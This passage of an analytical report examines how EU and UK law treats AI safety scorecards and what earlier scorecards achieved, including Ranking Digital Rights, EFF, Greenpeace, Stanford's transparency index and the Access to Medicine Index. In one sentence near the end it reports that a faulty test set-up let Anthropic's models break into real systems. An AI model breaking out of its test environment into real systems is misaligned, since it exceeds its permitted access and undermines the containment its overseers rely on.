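Supporters of common standards can reply that much disagreement has nothing to do with different interests. The raters that Berg and colleagues compared disagreed even about whether a company's chief executive also chaired its board, and nobody gains from conflicting answers to that question. Disclosure also helps only those who read it. A pension fund can compare two raters' long methodology documents, but a saver who sees a single letter grade on a fund's website probably won't.

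The dispute is partly about whether disagreement over facts matters more than disagreement over their importance. A regulator could standardise the definitions of facts, such as what counts as a workplace injury, and leave raters free to decide how much weight to give injuries. India's core rating comes closest to this, since it limits the evidence a rater may use.

Even modest standardisation has met resistance. ESMA's draft rules required raters to present their disclosures in the same order so that readers could compare them. FESE (2025), the federation of European stock exchanges, welcomed ESMA's decision not to impose templates but wanted raters to be free to arrange the information themselves. Deutsche Börse, a large exchange operator, owns most of the rater ISS STOXX.

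The European Commission must evaluate the EU's law on ESG ratings by 2 January 2029, including whether the ban on interference has helped to make ratings better and more reliable.

### Do the rules cover AI scorecards?

**Free scorecards in the EU.** The EU's definition of an ESG rating could cover AI safety grades. The AI Safety Index grades companies from A to F on domains that include governance and harm to the public. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, could argue that the Index does not follow a rule-based method, because each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. SaferAI would find that harder to argue, because its ratings use 65 weighted criteria.

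Neither organisation needs to obtain it. The law covers foreign raters only when they supply ratings under a contract, and the Institute is based in the United States and gives its Index away. SaferAI is French, so publishing on its own website would count as operating in the EU, but the law exempts ratings that non-profits publish for non-commercial purposes. AI Lab Watch was one person's work, and only organisations can be ESG raters under the law.

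A non-profit loses the exemption if it charges companies to submit data or be rated, or charges readers for any information about the ratings. CDP charges companies to answer its questionnaire, so it cannot use the exemption. SaferAI would also lose it by selling pension funds a spreadsheet of its detailed scores, even if its percentages stayed free. A charity that wanted to replace unreliable donations with modest fees from users would first have to register or apply for a licence.

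It is less clear whether the law covers newspapers. Its preamble exempts academics and journalists who publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, but it refers to them as individuals. A commercial newspaper that ranked AI developers every year for paying subscribers would have to argue that issuing ratings was not one of its professional services. ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) describes issuing ratings on a professional basis as issuing them "as a professional or commercial service", which does not settle whether such a newspaper would be covered.

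**Paid ratings in the EU.** If a start-up graded AI developers on safety and governance, from A to G, and sold the grades to fund managers, the EU rules would very probably apply wherever it was based. In Paris, it could register as a small rater. In San Francisco, it would need ESMA's recognition and a legal representative in the EU, because the United States has no equivalent law.

Once fully licensed, the start-up could not advise companies on their safety frameworks. SaferAI's work on G42's framework would probably count as consulting, which a licensed rater could not do even if it disclosed the connection.

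Several other products would remain outside the law:

- A database of AI incidents contains data and gives no grade.
- A credit rating that takes AI risks into account comes under the separate law on credit ratings.
- An audit that serves only to certify a developer does not count if it isn't aimed at investors.
- A score for an AI model is probably exempt, because the law covers ratings of organisations and financial products.

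The last exemption might not apply if a ranking of models effectively ranked the companies that made them, since the law also covers implicit ratings.

British law covers ratings that are provided by way of business and are likely to influence an investment decision. From June 2028, a firm selling grades of AI developers to British fund managers would need the FCA's authorisation. The Institute and SaferAI should not need it. According to Clifford Chance's *UK FCA consults on rules for ESG rating providers* (2025), the law excludes people abroad who provide ratings without payment.

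A British charity would need a different exclusion. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (ESG Ratings) Order 2025* (2025) lists one for "ancillary non-commercial provision". A campaign group that published one free AI scorecard a year alongside its other work would easily fit. A charity that did little except rate companies might have to show that its ratings were ancillary to other work, or that it was not providing them by way of business.

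These exemptions let critics publish without asking permission, but they also free scorecards from duties that would benefit readers. In the EU, a free scorecard need not disclose its conflicts of interest or let a company check the facts before publication. The preamble to the EU regulation asks exempt non-profits to try to follow the transparency rules anyway. An AI scorecard could do so with little effort, and could also give each company two days to correct factual errors.

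## How have non-profit scorecards graded technology companies?

Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit, grades internet and telecoms companies on privacy and free expression. It has voluntarily sent them its provisional findings since its first index in 2015, more than a decade before July 2026, when EU law began requiring ESG raters to show companies their data. During the same period, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Greenpeace graded technology companies on much shorter lists of demands. Stanford's index of AI developers borrows from both approaches.

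### The Ranking Digital Rights method

Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN journalist, founded Ranking Digital Rights in 2013. Its researchers base their criteria on human rights texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN's principles on business and human rights. The organization's *Methods & Standards* describes 58 indicators on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Each indicator consists of several narrow questions, called elements, about what a company discloses.

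Researchers use only documents the company has published by a cut-off date. A full answer to an element earns 100 points, a partial answer earns 50, and a refusal or no answer earns 0. Elements that don't apply are left out of the average. A second team checks the answers, and then each company can comment on its results. Staff change a score only if the company points them to a public document that supports the change. The final score is the average across all indicators, as a percentage.

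The indicator on data breaches in Ranking Digital Rights (2020), P15, has three elements: whether the company says it will notify the authorities without undue delay, whether it says how it will notify the people affected, and whether it says what it will do to limit the damage to them. A company that clearly promises the first, is vague about the second and omits the third gets 100, 50 and 0, so its score for the indicator is 50%.

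In 2017 and 2022, Samsung disclosed nothing about how it handles data breaches, so it earned no credit on the indicator for this, P15. By 2025 it had published a breach process that Ranking Digital Rights' *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* called one of the strongest among the companies assessed. Even a rise from 0 to 100 on P15 would add only about 2 points to a company's overall score if all indicators counted equally. In September 2022 Samsung told American customers about a data theft it had confirmed a month earlier. Because P15 gives points for the policy, neither the theft nor the delay would have affected Samsung's score on it.

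Ranking Digital Rights does not adjust its scores for restrictive laws. A company loses points for not publishing a government's demands for user data even if that government forbids it to, and Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process* encourages companies in this position to argue for better laws. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, by contrast, gave Chinese developers credit for the regulations they face.

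### Results from 2015 to 2026

Google led the first Ranking Digital Rights index with 65%, and only six of the 16 companies reached 50%. By 2019 the index covered 24 companies, and most of those it had followed since 2015 had improved. In 2020 the researchers added indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising, and most companies' scores dropped, including Samsung's, which fell from 29% to 23%. *Putting a check on Big Tech* (Oribhabor and Micek, 2021) notes that only two of the 26 companies in that edition scored above 50%. Since 2022, Ranking Digital Rights has graded internet platforms and telecoms companies in separate editions.

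The 2025 Big Tech edition covered 14 companies and 43 of their services. Microsoft came first with 50%, the same score as in 2022. Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) wrongly reported that no company had scored above 50% for the third time in a row. Two companies scored above 50% in the 2020 edition, and X, formerly Twitter, must have scored about 55% in 2022, because it lost 14.62 points to finish on 40%. The statement is true of the indicators on targeted advertising, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025).

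Ten of the 13 companies that had also appeared in 2022 improved, most of them only slightly. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) lists gains over three years of 4.43 points for Baidu, 1.17 for Amazon and 0.9 for Meta, and a loss of 0.27 for Apple. The large American companies largely stagnated, while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent advanced from low starting points.

The telecoms edition of June 2026 showed a similar pattern. The average score of the 12 companies rose from 29% in 2022 to 34%, and nine of them improved, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Telefónica of Spain came first with 57%, and Ooredoo of Qatar came last with 14%. MTN of South Africa and América Móvil of Mexico rose to second and third place. The top three of 2022, Telefónica, Vodafone and AT&T, all became less transparent. No company published figures on the content or accounts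 it had restricted under its own rules.

### What the index changed

Ranking Digital Rights' *10 Years of RDR* credits the group's index with pushing many companies to improve their policies. Telefónica and MTN publicised their rankings and used the indicators as a guide to what to fix. The group also works through investors, and helped draft a 2022 shareholder proposal asking Meta to assess how its targeted advertising affects human rights. The proposal won unusually strong support for a shareholder proposal at Meta, but it could not pass without the backing of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes. In 2025 Ranking Digital Rights found that Meta had become less open about whether it carried out such assessments.

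The group says a proposal at Alphabet contributed to the company's decision to drop FLoC, a plan to sort web users into groups for advertisers. Privacy campaigners, regulators and rival browser makers had also criticized FLoC, so it is uncertain how much the proposal contributed.

Ranking Digital Rights itself attributes the largest changes in scores to other causes. It says the Chinese companies gained because of a government crackdown on the industry and pressure from foreign investors. X's score fell after Elon Musk's takeover, when the company eliminated its human rights team and suspended its transparency reports. The telecoms companies' progress on governance may partly reflect the EU's sustainability reporting rules. Even Samsung's promise to report breaches without delay resembles EU data protection law as closely as it does the indicator.

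Some companies ignore the results. After the 2025 edition, the campaign group Access Now wrote to all 14 companies with a recommendation for each. By 20 October, only Meta and Microsoft had replied.

### The cost of keeping an index alive

New America, a Washington think tank, housed Ranking Digital Rights for its first decade. Ranking Digital Rights (2015) named the Knight, MacArthur and Ford foundations among its funders. In January 2024 the project moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, an Amsterdam non-profit that ranks companies on sustainable development. It became independent in April 2026, with Superbloom Design, an American non-profit, as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor lends a project its legal status so that the project can receive donations.

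Ranking Digital Rights' announcement *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* describes groups in the field struggling to survive funding cuts and facing pressure to accept corporate money. The 2022 and 2025 editions of its scorecard on internet platforms came out three years apart, and the last two on telecoms came out about three and a half years apart.

Long gaps between editions make an index less useful. A company that withdraws a policy just after the cut-off date may go years without losing points, and one that improves may wait as long for credit. The information in each edition is also several months old when it appears. The 2025 edition covered policies in force on 1 August 2024, so it missed the transparency report that X finally published that September and Meta's decision in January 2025 to end its American fact-checking programme.

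The scorecard is expensive because it is so detailed. Ranking Digital Rights asks questions about more than 300 aspects of company policy. If every question applied to all 43 services in the 2025 edition, researchers would have to give and check about 13,000 answers. The real number is lower because many questions don't apply or concern only the parent company, but somebody still has to reread every policy for each edition. The 2020 edition took more than 30 researchers. For 2025, Ranking Digital Rights' *Acknowledgments* (2025) lists a core team of five and a partner organisation that helped lead the research.

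Ranking Digital Rights dropped Yahoo from its 2025 edition after moving to a new host, the World Benchmarking Alliance. Yahoo had a relatively good record, but as a company owned by private equity it did not fit the Alliance's selection criteria.

AI Lab Watch had one unpaid author and lasted about a year and a half. The AI Safety Index has more money but needs volunteer reviewers for every edition.

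### Who Has Your Back

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published a simpler scorecard from 2011 to 2019. *Who Has Your Back* awarded technology companies a star for each demand they met, mostly on how they handled government requests for users' data. The 2014 edition had six criteria:

- requiring a warrant before handing over the content of messages
- telling users about government requests for their data
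- publishing regular figures on those requests
- publishing the company's guidelines for police
- defending users' privacy in court
- supporting stronger privacy law in Congress

Apple earned one star in each of the first three editions and all six in 2014, when nine of the 26 companies earned full marks. The scorecard probably deserves only part of the credit for this improvement. Edward Snowden had revealed the scale of American surveillance in June 2013, between the third and fourth editions, which gave companies a strong commercial reason to show customers that they would stand up to the government. The scorecard gave them a short, public list of ways to do so.

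So many companies had reached the top that the stars no longer showed differences between them. In 2015 EFF combined the criteria on warrants, published figures and police guidelines into a single star for accepted good practice, and added demands such as opposition to government "backdoors" into encrypted products. In 2018 it switched to grading how platforms remove content, and in 2019 only Reddit earned every star.

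EFF has not published another American edition and does not seem to have announced why. A likely reason is that the leading companies had met its simplest demands. It is harder to award a star for moderating content fairly than for publishing guidelines for police. Partner groups in Latin America and Spain adapted the format for their own countries.

### Greenpeace's guides

Greenpeace's *Guide to Greener Electronics*, first published in August 2006, gave 14 phone and computer makers scores out of 10 on toxic chemicals and recycling. Nokia and Dell came first with 7, while Apple got 2.7. Greenpeace also ran a campaign aimed at Apple's customers, "Green my Apple". In May 2007 Steve Jobs published an open letter, *A Greener Apple*, which set the end of 2008 as the deadline for removing the main chemicals at issue. He acknowledged the criticism from environmental groups but argued that Apple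 was already ahead of many competitors and had simply not publicised its plans.

Greenpeace initially gave companies points for promises as well as results, and some companies later missed their deadlines. It responded by deducting points from companies that backtracked, including Dell, HP and Lenovo. It added energy criteria in 2008. Greenpeace updated the guide several times a year at first, then less often, and published the last edition in 2017 after a five-year break.

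A second series, which began in 2011 with *How Dirty Is Your Data?*, graded companies on the electricity behind their data centres. Greenpeace had to estimate much of the power use because companies kept it secret. In 2012 it estimated that Apple's North Carolina site would need 100 megawatts, and Apple replied that the site would use about 20. The estimate was apparently far too high, but it got Apple to publish a figure. A month later Apple said its data centres would run entirely on renewable energy. In December 2011, after a long Greenpeace campaign, Facebook had agreed to favour sites with access to clean power.

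The final international edition of *Clicking Clean* (2017) gave Apple, Facebook and Google an A and Amazon a C. Greenpeace's East Asian office continued to publish regional rankings. Greenpeace, like EFF, did not prominently explain why it ended its international guides. Campaigners need companies that fall short of their demands, and the best-known firms had come much closer to meeting them. This was less true in the electronics guide, whose last edition gave Samsung a D- and Amazon an F.

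### Few criteria or many?

A short list of criteria makes each improvement visible in a company's score. In 2014, meeting one of EFF's six demands earned a company a sixth of the maximum score, whereas an excellent policy on data breaches could gain Samsung only about 2 points out of 100 from Ranking Digital Rights. With a short list, companies can also see exactly what to do, customers can understand the scores without reading a methodology, and updates take little work.

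Companies can meet every item on a short list, and they have little reason to improve on anything it omits. A strict yes-or-no mark also gives no credit for partial progress. Ranking Digital Rights avoids these problems by asking hundreds of questions, and no company has come close to full marks in ten years. But few outsiders can use so much detail. The group calls this the "RDR Paradox", a term it takes from the media scholar Lauren Kogen. In response, it has published separate scores on themes such as targeted advertising, along with a few recommendations for each company.

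An AI scorecard could copy this by putting five or six plain demands on its front page, such as "publishes a safety framework" and "names its outside testers", and the full set of indicators on later pages. It would need to replace a demand once most companies had met it, as EFF did in 2015.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton began scoring AI developers on 100 indicators, awarding one point for each one met. Their index combines yes-or-no marks, like EFF's, with a long list, like Ranking Digital Rights'. The indicators are split roughly equally among the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The stated aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was to encourage developers to share more information.

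In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then saw their provisional scores, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed raised the average by 9.71 points.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers used only public information to score ten companies for the first edition. For the second, they asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. These reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which explains much of the rise. The 2023 and 2024 averages are hard to compare because the method changed, but the second edition did make new information public, which was its purpose.

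The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the list of companies also changed. The table compares averages for different groups of companies, calculated from their published scores.

| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | 63 | |
| The four scored only in 2025 | | 22 |

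The nine companies that stayed lost about 6 points on average. The other 11 points of the fall came from replacing five fairly open developers with four secretive ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI).

A harder test accounts for part of the remaining 6 points. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. A developer could previously earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%. The researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves, although both companies had written their own the year before.

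Some companies did become more secretive. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The title of Stanford HAI's article *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) therefore fits several large developers but overstates the change across the industry. The article itself does mention the new criteria and companies.

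Ranking Digital Rights handles this problem better. To measure progress between 2022 and 2025, its researchers compared only questions that appeared in both editions, and they rescored a few old answers by current standards. The Future of Life Institute can make a similar comparison, since it kept nearly all its indicators in the latest AI Safety Index. Stanford's team could have scored the returning companies on both the old and new indicators for one year, though this would have added work to a project that already took a year.

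IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history, but it was for a model that cost about $10 million to build and was far from the frontier. The researchers also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a safety scorecard may do more to improve the worst large developers than the best ones. Even improvement among the worst isn't guaranteed, since xAI tied for last place with 14.

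To test a way to cut costs, the researchers also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude search public documents alongside the human team for the six companies that submitted no report. The agent found more than the humans on an average of 13 indicators per company and less on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers reviewed everything it found, including its evidence about Anthropic.

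## What has the Access to Medicine Index achieved in twenty years?

The Access to Medicine Index has outlasted Greenpeace's international guides and the American edition of *Who Has Your Back*. Wim Leereveld, a Dutch entrepreneur, set up the foundation behind it in 2003, and the first ranking came out in 2008. The tenth, published on 10 November 2026, covers twenty of the world's largest research-based drug companies. The Foundation presents it as marking two decades of work, although the first ranking came out only eighteen years earlier.

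### The two-year cycle

The Access to Medicine Foundation spends the first year of each cycle deciding what to expect of the companies. For the 2026 edition, its staff reviewed the 32 indicators of the 2024 edition and consulted more than 80 people from drug companies, governments, charities, universities and investment firms, according to the *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index*. A committee of 14 outside experts then settled disputed points and approved the result. Its members include a World Health Organization official, the head of South Africa's medicines regulator and an adviser to the drug industry's international federation.

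Staff also test the old indicators statistically. If most companies score high on an indicator, the Foundation may retire it or raise its standard. If companies struggle to answer a question, staff check whether the companies could reasonably collect the data. For 2026 the Foundation dropped its indicators on having a company-wide access strategy and on having a policy of planning for access during research, because companies had made enough progress on both. It also dropped an indicator on one-off donations.

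That left the index with 29 indicators in three areas, covering 113 countries and 84 diseases, conditions and pathogens. Governance, including board responsibility and sales practices, makes up 15% of the score. Research and development makes up 30%, and product delivery, including pricing, licensing and supply, makes up 55%.

In the second year, the companies fill in a detailed survey, and much of the information they give is unpublished. According to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers check the answers against drug regulators' records, a patent database, company reports and supporting documents, and ask the companies to clarify their answers. The Foundation's own staff do the scoring, and outside experts review key sections of the report.

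Staff score each indicator from 0 to 5 against a written guide. One indicator in the 2022 edition covered "inclusive business models", which are schemes meant to reach very poor patients and at least cover their own costs. A company got 5 if it had helped to develop a new scheme and expanded an old one, 4 if it had only expanded one, 3 if it had only developed one, and 0 if it had done neither. In 2024 this indicator had 4% of the total weight, so going from 0 to 5 would have added 0.2 to a company's overall score. In 2026 third place was only 0.17 points ahead of joint sixth.

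After publication, each company gets a report card that explains its strengths, weaknesses, any change in rank and what it could do next. The Foundation also takes the results to investors. Damiano de Felice, who then worked for the Foundation, told a United Nations panel in 2016 that more than 50 institutional investors with over $5 trillion in assets had pledged support for the Index. The Access to Medicine Foundation (2022) reported that investors had jointly pressed companies on access during 2021, and that staff had answered many investors' questions about particular companies.

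### What changed at the companies

The number of ranked companies with measurable goals for improving access rose from 8 in 2010 to all 20 in 2022, according to Open Consultants' *Independent Evaluation of the Access to Medicine Foundation* (2024). Companies also more often plan how a product will reach patients in poorer countries while it is still in development. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Access to Medicine Index* (2026) found such access plans for 69% of late-stage projects, more than triple the share in 2018.

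Many of the plans are limited. Among plans for projects on non-communicable diseases, such as diabetes, 43% cover only registration (official permission to sell the product), mostly in the richer of the countries concerned. A registered medicine can still be unaffordable or out of stock. Plans for cancer products cover an average of five countries. Registration is also incomplete for medicines already on the market. Health Policy Watch's *Pharmaceutical industry's medicine access efforts stall in poor nations, watchdog finds* reported from the 2024 edition that nearly half of essential medicines were unregistered in the countries where the burden of disease was highest.

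The same twenty companies' average score fell from 3.08 out of 5 in 2022 to 2.59 in 2026, partly because the Foundation raised its standards, much as Stanford's team did with its Transparency Index. But Milsom and McCoy (2025), in *Addendum to Corporate accountability in global health governance?*, found that in 2024 companies also did worse in areas where the standards had not risen, including licensing and the development of products for priority diseases. Jayasree Iyer, the Foundation's chief executive, said in 2024 that she had expected faster progress, according to Devex's *Some progress, but big pharma not moving fast enough to deliver access*.

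Companies can also lose high rankings. Johnson & Johnson came second in 2022 with a score of 4.03. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking* puts it thirteenth in 2026 with 2.26, while Bayer has climbed from ninth to fifth. Novartis now leads with 3.86, and AbbVie is last with 1.29.

### Did the Index cause the changes?

In its review of the Index's ten editions, the Access to Medicine Foundation made the fairly modest claim that the Index had "contributed to changing" how companies approach access. The Foundation's trend figures cannot show even that, because they cover only companies in the Index.

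Suppose that the number of ranked companies with measurable goals had risen from 8 to 20, while the number among twenty drug makers too small to be ranked had risen from 3 to 15. These equal gains of 12 would suggest that something other than the ranking was at work. If the smaller companies had gained only 4, the Index might explain up to 8 of the ranked companies' 12. Even then, a researcher would have to rule out pressures that fell only on large companies. The smaller companies might also have copied the Index's recommendations, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

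Such a comparison is hard because nearly all the largest research-based companies are in the Index, and a mid-sized firm with no business in Africa is a poor match for Pfizer.

Companies had other reasons to improve access. Research funders such as the Gates Foundation attach access conditions to their grants, campaigners have fought over drug prices since the HIV crisis of the 1990s, and companies wanted new customers in middle-income countries. Data in the 2026 edition suggest another explanation for the rise in access plans. Of the projects that companies develop with an access-oriented partner, 95% have a plan. If a third of late-stage projects had such a partner, 56% coverage among the rest would produce the overall figure of 69%. Part of the rise since 2018 could therefore come from companies taking on more of these partners, or from partners becoming more demanding.

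Some companies credit the Index with specific changes. In the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Endorsements*, Pam Cheng of AstraZeneca says the 2024 edition identified access planning as an area for improvement, and that the company then raised the share of its late-stage projects covered by access plans from 80% to 90%. AstraZeneca rose from joint fifth to third in the 2026 Index. Her account is better evidence than the industry-wide trend because it links a specific recommendation to a specific decision, but it comes from a page of testimonials that the Foundation chose. At 80%, AstraZeneca was also already well ahead of most other companies.

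### Three evaluations

Outside consultants have evaluated the Foundation's work three times. Technopolis Group's *Independent evaluation of the Access to Medicine Index (summary)* (2016) does not name a client but mentions recommendations that the consultants gave the Foundation. They mapped the ways a ranking might influence a company, then interviewed representatives of ranked and unranked companies, along with outsiders, to find out which ones mattered. They concluded that the Index had sped up existing access work and inspired some new activities. Companies admitted using it internally for learning and planning. De Felice quoted the evaluation as describing the Index as a contributor to change "in a complex environment fraught with competing influences".

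That conclusion is believable partly because it is limited. Managers know whether they have used a report card in a meeting, but they are less reliable judges of what their company would have done without it. A ranked company may also prefer praising the ranking to appearing indifferent to poor patients. The interviews with unranked companies helped, but they could not measure how much difference the Index made.

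Technopolis evaluated the Foundation again in 2021 and judged that it had grown from a small initiative into "a solid and efficient organisation", according to the Foundation's annual report. That judgement is about how well the organisation runs, not whether more patients get their medicines.

Open Consultants carried out the most ambitious evaluation, which the Foundation commissioned in 2024. The consultants interviewed more than 80 of the Foundation's stakeholders, reviewed documents and modelled costs and benefits. Among 75 respondents, 97% agreed that the Foundation's work was highly relevant, and 90% of interviewees thought it had made a significant contribution to access. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because people who work with an organisation are likely to think well of it.

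The model covered five types of product from six companies. Open Consultants estimate that if the companies meet their targets, they will reach 808 million patients and could avert 2.6 million deaths by 2030, and each dollar invested in the Access to Medicine Foundation would return $57. The consultants consider this an underestimate because the model leaves out all other products. The Foundation adds in a footnote that the estimates rest on a small sample.

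The model's inputs have larger problems. It counts targets as if the companies had already met them. It relies on a Foundation report on patient reach that, as PharmaVoice noted, found no consensus on how to count the patients companies reach. The consultants chose the six companies partly because they had data, so firms that measure little could not affect the result. Most importantly, the $57 return depends on how many patients the companies would have reached anyway, which the published summary does not estimate. If the Foundation deserved credit for only one patient in 57, the return would be about a dollar.

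### The critics

The most thorough criticism comes from the United Nations University's global health institute in Kuala Lumpur. In *Corporate accountability in global health governance?*, Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy (2024) reviewed all eight editions published up to 2022 and the scoring guide for each indicator. The Foundation declined their invitation to comment, so its position on most of their points has to come from its other publications.

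Their first complaint is about evidence. Companies supply most of the data, and the Foundation does not publish the raw material behind each score, so nobody else can recalculate the ranking. The Foundation responds that its researchers check companies' submissions against public sources and supporting documents. These checks should catch false statements about patents or approvals, which appear in official records, but they work less well for internal plans that exist only in a company's files.

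Milsom and colleagues also consider the standards lenient. In 2022 a company could get full marks on licensing by letting other manufacturers make a single relevant product, and some credit for an access strategy that covered only one country. The Foundation appeared to adjust indicators when many companies did badly, but not when many did well. It now treats a cluster of high scores as a reason to tighten or retire an indicator, and in 2026 it retired the one on ad hoc donations, which Milsom and McCoy had suggested removing.

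Their objection that the Index doesn't measure access itself has been harder to answer. None of its indicators directly measures what patients pay or whether they can afford it. In 2024 the Access to Medicine Foundation added an indicator on how companies measure "patient reach", the number of people who receive their products, but Milsom and McCoy pointed out that it rewards companies more for their reporting than for the number of people they reach. For the 2026 method, the Foundation dropped a reference to goals for improving patients' health, to make the indicators clearer. It acknowledged in November that limited detail in companies' reporting makes impact difficult to assess.

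The critics also worry that the Foundation is too close to the industry. Drug companies were the largest group in the consultations for the 2024 edition, at 21%, and several senior staff used to work in the industry. Among the funders, the Wellcome Trust owned shares in Roche, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and Stewart Investors owned shares in Roche. The Foundation also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it needs them to volunteer their data. It defends the consultations by saying that companies are more likely to act on expectations they helped to define. It takes no money from the companies it ranks, and it names its funders. It has also published some harsh findings, such as that only four of the twenty companies supported the 2001 Doha Declaration on poor countries' right to override drug patents without reservation.

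Afshin Mehrpouya and Rita Samiolo, two accounting scholars who studied how the Index's analysts work, found that because a ranking needs companies to differ, the analysts look for variation in what companies already do and build their standards around it. The 2026 methodology fits this account. Staff study the spread of scores on each indicator, and one of their stated principles is that the metrics should capture differences between companies. An indicator that every company fails can't help rank them, even if it concerns what patients most need. The method is good at getting the laggards to copy the leaders, but it gives the leaders less reason to go beyond what any of them has done. The Foundation would reply that its expectations come from consultation with many groups besides companies, and that they have risen over time.

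The critics' most serious charge is that the Index may do harm by weakening the case for regulation. Milsom and colleagues argue that a voluntary ranking can persuade governments that drug companies are already doing enough. Companies do use their ranks to present themselves as responsible. GSK (2026), for example, announced its second place as "reinforcing commitment to responsible access". The Index also leaves out subjects where a company's interests clash most directly with regulation, such as tax avoidance and lobbying against price controls, though it does mark companies down for lobbying against flexible patent rules.

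The Foundation says the Index complements other measures and does not replace them. de Felice argued that, whatever the law, companies will always have some choice about how responsibly they behave, and that a ranking can influence that choice. Both sides' arguments are plausible. The critics describe a mechanism but give no example of a government that held back because of the Index, and the Foundation has no example of a law that passed because of it. The Foundation consults the industry every two years and is unlikely to lead a campaign for price controls, so governments should not treat its silence on price controls as evidence that they are unnecessary.

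### Private evidence for AI scorecards

The AI Safety Index has a far thinner relationship with the companies it grades.

| | Access to Medicine Index, 2026 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20 | 9 |
| Time between editions | Two years | About seven months on average |
| Evidence from companies | Detailed survey, with supporting documents and follow-up questions; raw data unpublished | 35 questions, which five companies answered; answers published |
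| Who scores | The Foundation's staff, using written guides | Seven outside volunteers, using their own judgement |
| Latest evidence at publication | Over five months old | One to two months old |

The Foundation's approach would help most on subjects that AI companies seldom discuss in public. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because the companies disclose too little. It also had no way to see the faulty test set-up that let Anthropic's models break into real systems. A researcher who could read a company's rules for isolating test environments, and then ask how staff enforce them, would have had a better chance of noticing the weakness. Follow-up questions are as valuable as the documents, because a company can answer one emailed survey truthfully and still leave out important facts.

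Using private evidence would make the Future of Life Institute less independent, because a company could threaten to withhold its confidential security documents next time if the grade was poor. Readers would also have to trust a grade they couldn't check, whereas anyone can dispute SaferAI's published reasons for a score. The Institute can currently give xAI a failing grade without its cooperation, and it should be careful not to lose that freedom.

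It could limit the damage by using confidential evidence for only a few indicators, such as model security and the isolation of tests. It could publish which grades relied on that evidence, along with a second grade based on public evidence alone, which a company would get even if it refused to cooperate. Companies could comment on whether questions were clear and answers accurate, but they should have no vote on the standard. Outside reviewers, who already grade the companies, could read the confidential documents under a confidentiality agreement, so that staff who need the companies' goodwill would not be involved in scoring.

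For now, there is less risk that AI developers will use good marks to argue against regulation. A drug company that scores 3.73 out of 5 and ranks second can advertise that result, but the best grade any AI developer could quote in July 2026 was a C+. If the Institute consulted developers as often as the Foundation consults drug companies, the developers would first ask it to relax its absolute standard.

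The Foundation's work with investors would be easier to copy. An AI report card could give shareholders two or three specific questions to ask management, such as who can halt a test that goes wrong, and the next edition could record whether the company had answered them. The Foundation followed this pattern with AstraZeneca, giving it a specific recommendation in the 2024 Index and checking its response two years later.

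## Is there causal evidence that public ratings change company behaviour?

AstraZeneca extended its access planning after the Access to Medicine Foundation recommended it, but nobody can observe what the company would have done without the advice. A score can also rise because a company reports more about the same conduct, or because the rater has become more lenient.

Researchers address part of this problem with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at similar unrated companies from the change at rated ones. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rating, and the best-known study of public grades may not have met that condition.

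### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants letter grades, based on their health inspections, to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched inspections with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A had about 5% more revenue than those with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%.

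Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. These fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After further adjustments, including a comparison with digestive illnesses unrelated to food, they attributed a 20% fall to the grades. Nearly 30 governments around the world have since introduced restaurant grades, and the illness result came up in most of the debates about them.

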